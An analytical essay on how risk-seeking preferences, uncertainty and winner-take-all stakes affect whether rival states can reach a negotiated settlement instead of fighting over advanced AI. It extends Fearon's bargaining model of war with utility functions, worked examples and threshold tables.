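# Risk-seeking, ambiguity attitudes and the choice between settlement and a gamble on the AI future

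## Why rational rivals usually have a settlement they both prefer

The bargaining theory of war, a branch of political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states that dispute something, such as territory, money or influence, can divide it by agreement or fight over it, and fighting destroys lives and wealth that an agreement would have spared. Scholars who use the theory therefore ask why the two sides in any war did not agree on terms beforehand. The political scientist James Fearon gave the theory its standard form in 1995, and people who study artificial intelligence have since used it to ask whether states might fight over advanced AI.

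Fearon's main result is that if two rivals agree about the odds of a war, and neither likes risk, some settlement always exists that both prefer to fighting. The assumption about risk seems harmless for most disputes. It is more doubtful for advanced AI, because some analysts expect the first country to build it to gain power over all the others, and a leader might prefer a chance at that power to a safe share of it. Whether a settlement still exists then depends on the rivals' attitudes to risk and uncertainty, which most applications of the theory leave out.

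### War as a costly lottery

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that wars are costly and yet recur. In its model, two states, A and B, dispute an issue whose outcome $x$ can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. A wants an outcome near 1 and B wants one near 0, so $x$ can stand for the share of a territory that A ends up holding. If they fight, they enter what Fearon calls a costly lottery. A wins with probability $p$, the winner takes everything, and each side bears a cost, $c_A$ or $c_B$, whoever wins.

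The whole prize is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, so war is worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. We assume for now that each side values a share in proportion to its size. A then prefers a settlement to war if A's share $x$ is above $p - c_A$. B gets $1 - x$, so B prefers a settlement to war if $x$ is below $p + c_B$. The bargaining range between these two limits has width $c_A + c_B$, so it is not empty as long as fighting costs anything.

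Fearon illustrates this with two players who can either agree on how to split 100 dollars or each pay 20 dollars to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives one player between 30 and 70 dollars and the other the rest. A leader in that position could honestly call war worthwhile compared with getting nothing, but would still do better by settling. Fearon objects that earlier theories of war showed only that war could be worthwhile, not that it was better than a deal.

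If one side becomes stronger, the range shifts but doesn't disappear. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, fighting is worth 60 dollars to A and nothing to B, so A's share in a settlement lies between 60 and 100 dollars. Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to what the states stand to gain, so a larger prize makes the range a smaller share of the prize. With a prize of 1,000 dollars, even odds and a cost of 20 dollars each, the range runs from 480 to 520 dollars, which is 4 percent of the prize instead of 40 percent. A contest over advanced AI could look like this if the prize is enormous and the fight itself (a cyberattack, say) costs little. Some settlements would still be better for both sides than fighting, but it would take much less to eliminate the range.

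Wars still happen, and Fearon finds two explanations convincing. The first is private information. If each player in the example is sure of winning, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and no split of 100 dollars gives 80 to both. Rational players with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so this disagreement has to come from something only one side knows, such as the quality of its weapons. Telling the other side may not help, because both have a reason to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Before 1914 Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to the promise once it had grown stronger.

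Suppose that A and B hold the same beliefs about the odds. This assumption applies from here on, except where disagreement about the odds is itself the subject. It rules out private information as a cause of conflict, so any remaining conflict must come from what the two sides want or from their inability to commit to an agreement.

### The assumptions, and the one about risk

The result needs three assumptions, and Fearon thinks none of them is especially strong. One is that both states know there is a single true probability that A would win, even if their estimates of it differ. Another is that the states can divide what they are fighting over. He argues that most disputes have several dimensions, and that states can add money or link issues. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Where an issue allows only two outcomes, the parties could in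 principle take turns or draw lots.

The remaining assumption is that neither state likes risk. In Fearon's loose wording, each side prefers half of whatever is at issue to an even chance of all or nothing. The place where the proof needs this is easiest to see in Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature. They give each side a share equal to its chance of winning, so that a state with a 70 percent chance gets 70 percent of the prize. A state that does not like risk values that share at least as highly as a 70 percent chance of the whole:

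$$u(p) \ge p \cdot u(1) + (1-p) \cdot u(0) = p > p - c$$

Here $u$ is the state's utility, the value it puts on a share. The first inequality holds for any state that is risk-neutral or risk-averse, and the last holds because war is costly. If the state is risk-seeking, the first inequality reverses and the proof fails. A settlement may still exist, because the costs of war give both sides a reason to settle, but this depends on how strong the state's preference for risk is compared with those costs.

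Fearon briefly defends the assumption that leaders are not risk-seeking. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a "compulsive gambler" who accepts a series of gambles whose expected outcome is the loss of state and regime. He doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, "Hitler being a possible exception".

This is a plausibility argument, and Fearon offers no data on leaders to support it. It also depends on leaders gambling repeatedly. Someone who stakes everything on a fair coin five times in a row has about a 3 percent chance of still owning anything, so habitual gamblers should be rare among leaders who last. But a leader can like one particular gamble without being a habitual gambler, and a contest over advanced AI might come only once. The rarity of such leaders in history is also little comfort when only two or three governments are in the contest and each has one leader. The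 defence seems good enough for a general theory of war but rather weak for this case.

### Risk attitudes, and how risk differs from ambiguity

Three people each choose between a certain sum and a coin toss for 100 dollars. The toss is worth 50 dollars on average.

- A risk-averse person takes 45 dollars for certain and gives up the toss.
- A risk-neutral person goes by the average alone, and so takes 51 dollars but refuses 49.
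- A risk-acceptant (or risk-seeking) person turns down 55 dollars in order to toss the coin.

A risk-averse person's utility curve is concave, meaning each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, while a risk-acceptant person's curve is convex, so each further dollar adds more. Linch's essay *The puzzle of war*, an introduction to Fearon for general readers, gives the example of a state that prefers a 33 percent chance of capturing a city to getting half the city for certain. The gamble is worth a third of the city on average, less than the certain half, but the state may have judged the odds correctly and still prefer it. A leader who attacks because he overrates his army is instead too optimistic about the odds, and he may dislike risk as much as anyone.

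Risk aversion preserves the bargaining range and can also create one by itself. Suppose fighting costs nothing and both players in the 100-dollar example value a share by its square root, so that a quarter of the money is worth half as much to them as all of it. Each player then values an even chance of winning everything the same as 25 dollars for certain, so both prefer any split between 25 and 75 dollars to a fight.

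Attitudes to risk concern gambles with known odds, whereas ambiguity is uncertainty about the odds themselves. A person can be comfortable betting on a coin known to be fair and still refuse to bet on one that a stranger has bent and nobody may toss beforehand. Fearon's assumption that there is one true probability of victory is compatible with ambiguity, because two governments may accept that this probability exists and be unable to say whether it is nearer 20 percent or 70.

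Both sides may even be equally ignorant of the odds. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a war between AI systems and humans, and gives several reasons why nobody could estimate the odds of such a war well, including that none has ever taken place. He considers the reply that both sides might find the odds equally hard to judge and so still agree, but he doubts they would, because humans and AI systems may reason from evidence in very different ways. The reply is stronger for two human governments looking at the same new technology. They could have common beliefs in the sense that both consider the same set of probabilities possible. What they would do then depends on how each behaves when it does not know the odds, which the 100-dollar example cannot show because its odds are given.

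### Three gambles over advanced AI

Discussions of a "gamble" on AI conflate three things: a fight with the rival, a race against the rival, and a bet both sides make together that the technology will be safe. A settlement means something different in each case.

The fight is closest to Fearon's model. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. They expect great powers to stop a rival from racing to build ASI, through cyberattacks on its data centres or physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. The prize in such a fight is what many writers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*,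 Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that AI can give a state this advantage, and they report that published views on the likelihood of a preventive war vary dramatically. They add that a rival's fear could be enough to cause an attack even if the advantage turns out to be impossible.

A settlement would divide the gains from AI. The leading state might share the income and guarantee its rival's security, and in return the rival would leave the leader's data centres alone. Patell and Guest explore a strategy for the leader's half of such a deal, in which the United States would show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it gained the means to do so.

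In a race, neither side attacks the other, but both spend money and hurry, and whoever arrives first takes most of the prize. The race can also be read as a costly lottery, where $p$ is the chance that A arrives first and the costs are the money spent and the safety work skipped. A settlement would limit what each side builds or how fast it builds it, perhaps with the shares fixed in advance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) distinguishes two ways of making such an agreement hold. A commitment mechanism changes what a side gains by cheating. Verification leaves those gains unchanged and lets each side see that the other is complying, which is enough if each would rather comply as long as the other does. However, inspectors may learn security information unrelated to the agreement, and this problem is worse for technologies that are more widely used. This is one reason Katzke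 and Futerman doubt that arms control over AI in general would succeed.

The shared bet is on whether there will be a prize at all. If an advanced system escapes human control or causes some other catastrophe, both rivals lose, and so does everyone else. Dividing the prize more fairly doesn't make catastrophe less likely, so a settlement has to set how much risk the rivals take, for example through a joint delay or tests that every system must pass before anyone builds a stronger one.

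A liking for risk can keep two governments from agreeing in a fight, but in the shared bet, two governments that both like risk may agree to take the chance. The race still affects that bet, because hurrying worsens the odds for everybody. Miles Brundage argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, where he warns that rapid development is already driving developers to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents.

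### What writers on AI have taken from Fearon

Delaney's essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) applies the theory to AI. In his example, a country called Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. Delaney says both would be better off if Weakville handed over 80 percent of the expected spoils without a fight. He then asks what could prevent the deal and organises his answer around Fearon's two mechanisms.

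On private information, Delaney observes that satellites can count data centres but cannot see which algorithms run inside them, and that this problem gets worse once developers keep their best models to themselves. Well-placed spies would help. He worries more about commitment. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. With that advantage, it could ignore any treaty it had signed earlier, because nobody could punish it. Its rivals can foresee this, and so may prefer to strike first. In a footnote, Delaney agrees with Fearon that indivisible stakes are a weaker explanation for war. He does not discuss attitudes to risk.

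Yet the Strongland example depends on attitudes to risk. The payment satisfies Strongland only if it values a certain 80 percent of the spoils at least as much as an 80 percent chance of all of them, less the cost of the war. If Strongland liked the gamble enough, it would refuse the payment even if it could see Weakville's full strength and the treaty were unbreakable, so Delaney's two remedies, more transparency and better commitment mechanisms, would not lead it to settle.

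Other writing on AI also explains conflict mainly by the same two mechanisms, information failures and commitment problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites Fearon for conflicts that arise when agents are unsure of each other's capabilities and objectives. Goldstein builds his case on both mechanisms, and Patell and Guest treat preventive war as a question of credible commitment. The general literature on war has a similar focus. Fearon concludes that essentially two mechanisms explain war between rational states. Baliga and Sjöström list the simplifying assumptions of their survey, including a divisible prize and unitary actors, but they state the assumption that actors are not risk-seeking only in a footnote and in the set-up of their model.

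Risk-seeking can create exceptions. Linch lists it with hatred and honour among the "unreasonable preferences" that can lead a rational state to war. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which is about conflict between AI systems, has one sentence on risk-seeking, grouping it with spite as a preference that makes an agent more prone to conflict. He thinks such preferences shrink the set of outcomes that both sides prefer to fighting, and so make the other causes of conflict more dangerous. This holds as long as some of those outcomes remain. If risk-seeking is strong enough to eliminate them all, the rivals will fight even if neither has private information and both would keep their promises.

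## How a preference for risk removes the bargaining range

The preference for risk needed to eliminate every settlement depends on the losses that fighting causes, the odds of winning, and whether one or both rivals like risk. We can calculate how strong it must be with a simple utility function.

### The smallest share each side will accept

Suppose that a side values a share $x$ of the prize at

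$$u(x) = x^{\rho}$$

Winning the whole prize is then worth 1 and winning none of it is worth 0 for any $\rho$. The value of $\rho$ determines how much a side values the shares in between. A side is risk-neutral if $\rho = 1$, risk-averse if $\rho$ is lower, and risk-acceptant if it is higher. At $\rho = 2$, for example, half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so the side would give up a guaranteed half for any chance above 25 percent of winning the whole.

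The lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* combine this function with Fearon's model. War is still worth $p - c_A$ to A, because a war ends with everything or nothing, and $\rho$ does not affect the value of either. (The costs here are amounts of utility, as they are in Fearon's article.) What changes is the share that would make A equally well off without a war. A accepts a settlement if $x^{\rho_A}$ is at least $p - c_A$, and B's condition has the same form, so the two minimum shares are

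$$x_A = (p - c_A)^{1/\rho_A} \qquad x_B = (1 - p - c_B)^{1/\rho_B}$$

The bargaining range is empty if the smallest shares the two rivals would accept add up to more than 1, because no division of the prize could then satisfy both. War is worth some fraction of the prize to each side, and raising that fraction to the power $1/\rho$ makes it larger when $\rho$ is above 1. A side that likes risk more therefore wants a larger share in a settlement.

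Take even odds and costs of 0.2 for each side, as in the 100-dollar example, so that war is worth 0.3 to both. Two neutral rivals each accept 0.30, and A's share in a settlement can be anything from 0.30 to 0.70. At $\rho = 1.5$ each side wants at least $0.3^{2/3}$, or about 0.45, so the range runs only from 0.45 to 0.55. At $\rho = 2$ each wants 0.55 and there is nothing to agree on. The range disappears once each side wants more than half:

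$$0.3^{1/\rho} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho = \frac{\ln 0.3}{\ln 0.5} \approx 1.74$$

The lecture notes contain a similar case in which A has a 40 percent chance of winning. The bargaining range again exists at 1.5 but not at 2, and the formula gives a threshold of about 1.77.

A side with $\rho$ at the threshold of 1.74 is indifferent between half the prize for certain and a 30 percent chance of all of it. This is a strong taste for gambling, since the gamble gives up two fifths of the expected prize, and both sides must have it before the settlement disappears. The result doesn't depend on the power function. If two rivals are alike and the odds are even, an equal split is acceptable to both whenever some settlement is. The range is therefore empty exactly when each of them values half the prize below 0.3, whatever the rest of the curve looks like.

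When the odds are uneven, the bargaining range can survive a stronger preference for risk. If costs are 0.1 for each side, the threshold is about 1.32 at even odds and about 1.49 when one side has an 80 percent chance of winning. For given costs and a common $\rho$ above 1, the sum of the two minimum shares is largest when the odds are even. If the weaker side has no net gain from fighting, for example because it has a 20 percent chance of winning and a cost of 0.2, it would accept any share, so the range never disappears.

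### When only one side likes risk

Suppose that A likes risk and B is neutral, with even odds and costs of 0.2 again. B still accepts 30 percent, however much A likes gambling. That leaves up to 70 percent for A, and the range survives until A wants more than this:

$$0.3^{1/\rho_A} = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho_A = \frac{\ln 0.3}{\ln 0.7} \approx 3.4$$

An A with this $\rho$ would be willing to swap a certain 70 percent of the prize for a 30 percent chance of all of it, and would value half the prize at less than a tenth of the whole. Few people would make such a swap with anything they cared about.

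A risk-neutral B can keep the peace by accepting a smaller share. A's liking for risk raises the share it demands, but B can give up 20 percentage points more than in an equal split and still do no worse than in a war. When both sides like risk, each wants extra compensation for giving up the gamble, and neither is willing to provide it. A risk-averse B can give up even more than a neutral one. With $\rho_B = 0.5$, it accepts as little as 9 percent of the prize, and A's threshold rises to about 12.8.

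This protection is unfair to the side that provides it. If A has a $\rho$ of 2 and B is neutral, A's share of any settlement is between 55 and 70 percent, even though the two are equally strong. Because A's taste for risk improves its terms, A also has a reason to appear more reckless than it is.

Taking this into account changes the result of Delaney's example of Strongland and Weakville. Suppose fighting costs each country 0.1, Weakville is risk-neutral, and Strongland has a $\rho$ of 3. Strongland has an 80 percent chance of winning, so it values war at 0.7. It values a guaranteed 80 percent of the spoils at only 0.51, so it rejects that offer. But it would accept 89 percent, and Weakville would rather give up anything up to 90 percent than fight. Refusing the "fair" split, which is proportional to the odds, therefore doesn't prove that no settlement exists.

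### How much fighting costs, and who pays

The table gives the threshold at even odds for several levels of cost, first when both rivals like risk equally and then when one likes risk and the other is risk-neutral.

| Cost of war to each side | A's share in a settlement if both are neutral | Threshold $\rho$ if both like risk | Threshold $\rho$ if only one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
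| 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.32 | 1.79 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 1.74 | 3.38 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 2.32 | 7.21 |

The top row covers fights that cost little relative to the prize, such as a 1,000-dollar prize with costs of 20 dollars. Here even a slight preference for risk removes the bargaining range, if both rivals prefer a 48 percent chance of everything to half for certain. A neutral opponent gives little protection either, because it can concede very little before it prefers to fight. A risk-averse opponent still helps. With a $\rho$ of 0.5, it accepts 23 percent of the prize, which raises the other side's threshold for fighting from 1.12 to about 2.8.

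If a contest over advanced AI belongs in the top row, the argument for a settlement depends mostly on the assumption that nobody likes risk. It is much less clear whether the contest does belong there. A cyberattack may do little damage, but a war between nuclear powers that starts with one may do a lot, and rivals who expect escalation belong much further down the table.

The form of the losses also matters. So far each side has lost a fixed amount of utility in a war, whether it wins or not, which suits losses like grief for the dead. If fighting instead destroys a fifth of the prize, the winner gets 0.8 and the loser nothing. War is then worth $0.5 \times 0.8^{\rho}$ to each side, and the minimum share is $0.8 \times 0.5^{1/\rho}$, which exceeds one half when $\rho$ is above roughly 1.47.

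This figure is lower than the 1.74 found earlier because destroying a fifth of the prize is a smaller loss than a cost of 0.2 to each side. Only the winner bears it, and each side has an even chance of winning. For risk-neutral rivals, it leaves a range from 0.40 to 0.60, the same as a utility cost of 0.1 each, for which the threshold is 1.32. To match the original range of 0.30 to 0.70, the war would have to destroy two fifths of the prize, and the threshold would then be about 3.8. So when both kinds of cost would leave neutral rivals the same range, destruction of the prize preserves the settlement better than a fixed loss of utility does.

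The reason is that a side with a high $\rho$ puts most of the value on the last part of the prize, and a war that ruins two fifths of the prize removes that part. At $\rho = 2$, the 60 percent left for the winner is worth only 0.36 times as much as the whole prize. If war ruins half the prize or more, no preference for risk, however strong, can eliminate the bargaining range, because even the winner would get no more than an equal split guarantees.

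In Fearon's own illustration, both players pay 20 dollars to fight. If each pays out of 20 dollars that it already owns, and $\rho$ applies to everything it owns afterwards, the threshold is about 1.94. The three versions give risk-neutral rivals the same bargaining range, but their thresholds are 1.74, 1.94 and 3.8. For AI, it would therefore help to know whether a fight would wreck the data centres and chip factories that the winner hopes to use, or leave them intact and cause deaths and financial losses elsewhere.

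### The frontier that bends inward

The same result is easy to see in a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis, B's on the vertical axis, and a point for each way of dividing the prize. The points form the utility frontier, which runs from (0, 1), where B has everything, to (1, 0), where A has everything.

If both sides are neutral toward risk, the frontier is a straight line with its midpoint at (0.5, 0.5). If both are risk-averse, it bulges outward. If both like risk, it sags inward, so an equal split gives each side a utility of 0.35 at $\rho = 1.5$ and only 0.25 at $\rho = 2$, while the endpoints stay the same.

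War is a single point in this drawing. A costless war at even odds would lie at the midpoint of the straight line between the frontier's two ends, because it gives an even chance of each. Costs of 0.2 to each side move the point to (0.3, 0.3), whatever the value of $\rho$. The settlements that both sides prefer to war lie on the stretch of frontier above and to the right of this point. As $\rho$ rises, the frontier sags and this stretch gets shorter. At $\rho = 1.74$ the frontier passes through the war point. At higher values the war point lies outside the frontier, and no division of the prize gives both sides at least as much as war does.

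The frontier bends less when one side is risk-neutral. If A has $\rho = 2$ and B is risk-neutral, the division that gives A a utility of 0.3 gives B 0.45, which is more than the 0.3 B expects from war.

Fighting is an odd way for two risk-seeking parties to get the gamble they want, since they could reach any point on the straight line by drawing lots for the whole prize, and avoid the costs of war. The model as it stands leaves out this option and compares only a division of the prize with a war.

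### Where the idea comes from, and what a share is a share of

Bueno de Mesquita connected attitudes to risk with war before Fearon did. In *The War Trap Revisited* (1985), he added these attitudes to his 1981 theory by letting states' utility functions be concave or convex. The theory's basic claim is that war can be rational when both sides expect more utility from fighting than from staying at peace. In the original version, a leader compared winning, losing and the status quo.

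The earlier expected utility theory of war allowed only three outcomes, which left no room for compromise. Morrow (1985), in *A Continuous-Outcome Expected Utility Theory of War*, extended the theory to a continuous range of outcomes and looked for assumptions that the earlier version had left unstated. Fearon credits him with introducing the idea of a bargaining range. Both ingredients of the result, risk attitudes and the bargaining range, were therefore available a decade before Fearon's article. Bueno de Mesquita had treated risk attitudes as an ordinary part of the explanation of war, but Fearon assumed that states were not risk-seeking.

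The calculation with $\rho$ shares a weakness of the older theories. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, points out that "risk-acceptant" has a meaning only relative to some scale that measures the prize. The definition compares a gamble with its average outcome, which exists only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of something, as they do for money and territory. Most government decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty or intervene in a war, have no such scale.

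Bueno de Mesquita's original theory dealt with this by placing losing, the status quo and winning at equal distances. O’Neill shows that the choice is arbitrary. If an analyst splits "losing" into losing badly, losing, and losing indecisively, the distances change, and the same leader with the same preferences can go from risk-averse to risk-acceptant. (Later attempts to estimate states' attitudes from their alliances and policies have problems of their own.)

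There may be more than one good scale for the same outcomes, and whether someone counts as risk-seeking can depend on which one is used. O'Neill imagines someone who invests 10,000 dollars for ten years at an uncertain rate of interest. If her utility is the interest rate to the power 3/2, she is risk-seeking in terms of interest rates. But the final sum grows with compound interest, and in terms of that sum the same preferences are risk-averse, at least for interest rates above about 6 percent.

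This objection limits what $\rho$ can tell us, but it does not undermine the condition for a settlement. Suppose that two rivals in the AI contest measure their shares in computing power, and an analyst measures them in income instead. Each rival's $\rho$ will change, but any rivals who preferred war to every possible division will still do so, because changing the units does not change how they rank the divisions against fighting. The objection does rule out applying a $\rho$ from one setting to another. A president's caution with her savings, or even with territory, doesn't establish that $\rho$ is below 1 for shares of the power that advanced AI might bring, particularly if half of that power is worth much less than half as much as all of it.

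O'Neill suggests comparing decision-makers with one another instead of with a neutral standard. If two leaders face similar choices between a safe option and a gamble, the one who takes the gamble at lower odds of success is more risk-acceptant. This comparison does not require a scale for the prize, but it cannot show whether either leader is past the threshold. That still requires knowing how much each leader values a compromise relative to winning, losing and the costs of fighting.

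### When power shifts over time

The calculations above assume that the odds are fixed. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow examined what happens when one state is rising and the other declining. They concluded that war depends on how differently the two states evaluate the changing risks, and that the shift in power is not itself a motive for war.

Their model covers a period in which the rising state overtakes the declining one. At any moment the rising state can demand concessions, and the declining state can either give in or resist, which means war. A war settles the division for the rest of the period according to the balance of power when the war starts. If the declining state gives in, it keeps conceding more as it weakens. Resisting therefore lets it lock in today's relatively good terms, but at the cost of war. Early on, the declining state resists because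 it would enjoy those terms for a long time. After some critical moment, it gives in.

One would expect a declining state that likes risk to go on resisting for longer. The lecture notes *War and Power* rework the model with the power function used above, and there the critical moment is

$$t_c = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2(1+\rho)(2+\rho)}{\rho}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{C}{\gamma}}$$

where $C$ is the declining state's cost of war and $\gamma$ is the speed of the shift. Time runs from −1 to 1, and the two states are equally strong at 0. Cheaper wars and faster shifts make the state resist until later. A higher $\rho$ does the same, but only up to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Beyond that point, a greater liking for risk makes the state give in earlier.

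If $C/\gamma$ is 0.04, a state with a $\rho$ of 0.5 resists until time 0.23, a neutral state until 0.31, and a state with a $\rho$ of 1.41 until 0.32. The critical moment then falls back to 0.31 at $\rho = 2$ and to 0.23 at $\rho = 4$. The state resists in order to avoid a decline, and at both extremes a decline takes away less utility. A very risk-averse state is nearly as content with a small share as with a large one. A very risk-acceptant state puts a high value only on near-total victory, so it loses little utility when other outcomes get worse.

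The turning point depends on the choice of function. Kim and Morrow used a different one for the declining state, $V(x) = 1 - x^{1/\rho}$, where $x$ is the rising state's share. It too is concave for $\rho$ below 1 and convex above, but its turning point is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and they regarded values below that as extreme. So in their version a greater liking for risk normally makes the declining state give in sooner. The power function gives the opposite result for every $\rho$ from 0.71 to 1.41, the region around neutrality where most governments presumably are. Neither function is obviously the right one, so I would not rely on any general statement about how a liking for risk affects a declining power's willingness to fight.

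The model's results for the rising state are a little firmer. Before the critical moment, a challenge means war, so the rising state must decide whether to fight now or wait until its rival will give in without fighting. Kim and Morrow find that it is more likely to fight if it likes risk more, if it is less satisfied with the status quo, if war would do less damage, and if its power is growing slowly, which makes waiting less rewarding. They could not prove all of this in general and relied partly on numerical calculations over values they considered reasonable. The pattern does not hold for states that are very dissatisfied, or for risk-averse states that are already fairly content.

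In this model, a fast shift in power, which many people expect from AI, makes the declining state resist until later but also gives the rising state a reason to be patient.

There are two further reasons for caution about the model. First, before the critical moment the rivals can choose only between the status quo and war, so Fearon's question of why they do not negotiate something better than both does not arise. Second, the model adds up utility over time in a way that O'Neill criticises in a later model by Morrow. He compares a single coin toss, which pays either 10 dollars on each of four days or nothing on any of them, with a separate toss for 10 dollars every day. A risk-averse person prefers the separate tosses because they are unlikely all to go wrong, but adding up each day's expected utility makes the two options equal. A war that settles the division for the whole period resembles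 the single toss, so the method misses one of the things a gambler might like about war.

### When the rivals do not know each other's limits

If both rivals know everything about each other, a preference for risk below the threshold changes the terms of a settlement but does not cause a war. Tarar (2022), in *Risk preferences, uncertainty, and war*, describes this as an all-or-nothing mechanism and shows that it does not carry over to rivals with private information. When one side has to make an offer without knowing whether the other will accept it, the offer is itself a gamble. Even a small increase in either side's willingness to take risks then makes war more likely, whether the sides are risk-averse or risk-acceptant overall, and even when a bargaining range still exists.

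A variation on a case in *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* illustrates this, temporarily dropping the assumption that the rivals know the same things. Each side is equally likely to win a war, which would cost A 0.2. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. B is risk-neutral. A does not know what war would cost B and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A larger demand gives A more if B accepts but makes B less likely to accept.

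- A neutral A demands 90 percent of the prize, and the chance of war is 40 percent.
- With a $\rho$ of 1.2, A demands about 96 percent, and the chance of war is about 46 percent.
- With a $\rho$ of 0.8, A demands about 83 percent, and the chance of war is about 33 percent.

The demands are this high because B's costs might be as large as the prize, so only the differences between them are informative. In all three cases there is a settlement that both sides prefer to war, whatever B's cost turns out to be, but A's attitude to risk still changes the chance of war by 13 percentage points.

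This weakens Fearon's defence of his assumption about risk. The rarity of compulsive gamblers among leaders is a good reply to the worry that the bargaining range might be empty, but it does not answer Tarar's mechanism, in which replacing an ordinary, cautious leader with a slightly less cautious one makes war more likely. Governments can rarely observe a rival's costs and resolve, so this gradual effect is probably more common than an empty bargaining range.

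Tarar also shows that uncertainty about the rival's attitude to risk can lead to war. Return to even odds and known costs of 0.2, and suppose that A is risk-neutral and makes the demand. If B is also risk-neutral, it will accept A having up to 70 percent. If B has a $\rho$ of 2, it will accept only 45 percent. A can therefore demand 45 percent and be sure of peace, or demand 70 percent and risk war. If A thinks the two types of B are equally likely, the larger demand is worth $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5$ to A, which is more than 0.45. A therefore demands 70 percent, and half the time this leads to a war that the smaller demand would have prevented. A would make the larger demand whenever it thought the probability that B was risk-neutral was above about 38 percent.

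B cannot prevent this just by telling A that it likes risk, because a risk-neutral B would bluff by saying the same thing. A proposer can also use risk as a tactic. In *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, Hwang (2025) studies repeated bargaining between a proposer and an opponent with a veto, both of whom have private information. He finds one type of equilibrium in which the proposer is more risk-seeking and engages in brinkmanship, and another in which the proposer is more risk-averse and does not.

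## When winner-take-all stakes make compromise worth too little

The calculations with $\rho$ show how strong a taste for gambling has to be to remove the bargaining range, but not why a government would have such a taste. A common answer is that the AI contest is winner-take-all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

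Calling the stakes "winner-take-all" can be a prediction that one side will end up with everything, or a claim that both sides value a shared outcome less than their fair chance at the whole. Only the claim about values can rule out a settlement.

### A single winner still leaves room for a settlement

Suppose that A and B divide the resources for building AI, such as chips, electricity and engineers, and that sooner or later one of them will dominate the other. If A has a share $x$ of the resources, its chance of final dominance is

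$$q(x) = \frac{x^3}{x^3 + (1-x)^3}$$

and B has the remaining chance. An equal split gives each side an even chance, but 60 percent of the resources gives a 77 percent chance and 80 percent gives a 98 percent chance. Neither side cares about anything except dominance, which is worth 1.

War again has even odds and reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, so it is worth 0.3 to each. A therefore accepts any settlement that gives it at least a 30 percent chance of dominance, which requires about 43 percent of the resources. B needs the same, so A's share can range from about 43 to 57 percent. If chances of dominance were proportional to resources, the range would be 30 to 70 percent.

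The range is narrower, but it cannot disappear. Whatever the division, the two sides' chances of dominance add up to 1, while war is worth only 0.6 to them together. As A's share grows, its chance of dominance rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it must pass through the values between 0.3 and 0.7 that both sides prefer to war. This remains true if higher powers, which make a small lead more decisive, replace the cubes in the formula.

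| Power in the formula | Chance of dominance with 60 percent of the resources | A's share in a settlement, costs of 0.2 each | A's share in a settlement, costs of 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.480 to 0.520 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.493 to 0.507 |
| 5.4 | 90% | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.496 to 0.504 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.498 to 0.502 |

A range this narrow is still a practical problem. In the bottom right corner, the two governments would have to keep the division within a fifth of a percentage point of equality. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often very inaccurate. If even the smallest lead decided everything, only an exactly equal split would work, so the resources would in practice be indivisible. Rivals could then fight even though a settlement that both prefer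 exists, because they cannot measure the division or trust each other to keep to it.

### When a share is worth less than a fair chance

Now suppose that the division is permanent and neither side ever dominates. In the extreme case, each side values only total control, so any smaller share is worth 0 to it. War is still worth 0.3 to each side, and no division gives both sides that much. They will fight unless war costs one of them at least as much as its chance of winning is worth, in which case that side would rather surrender.

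Few governments can be that extreme, so consider a milder version. A share $x$ is worth $\lambda x$ as long as the rival has the rest, and sole control is worth 1. The difference, $1 - \lambda$, is a bonus for having no rival. A then needs a share of at least $(p - c_A)/\lambda$ and B needs at least $(1 - p - c_B)/\lambda$. These add up to more than 1, and the range is empty, if

$$1 - \lambda > c_A + c_B$$

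Compromise fails only if the bonus for sole control exceeds the combined costs of war. If those costs are 0.2 for each side, the bonus has to be more than 40 percent of the prize's value; if they are 0.02 each, more than 4 percent. The odds of winning don't change these thresholds, provided that both sides expect a net gain from fighting. If only one side cares about the bonus, with even odds and costs of 0.2 each, that side has to value it at more than 57 percent of the prize, because its rival can again keep the peace by accepting less.

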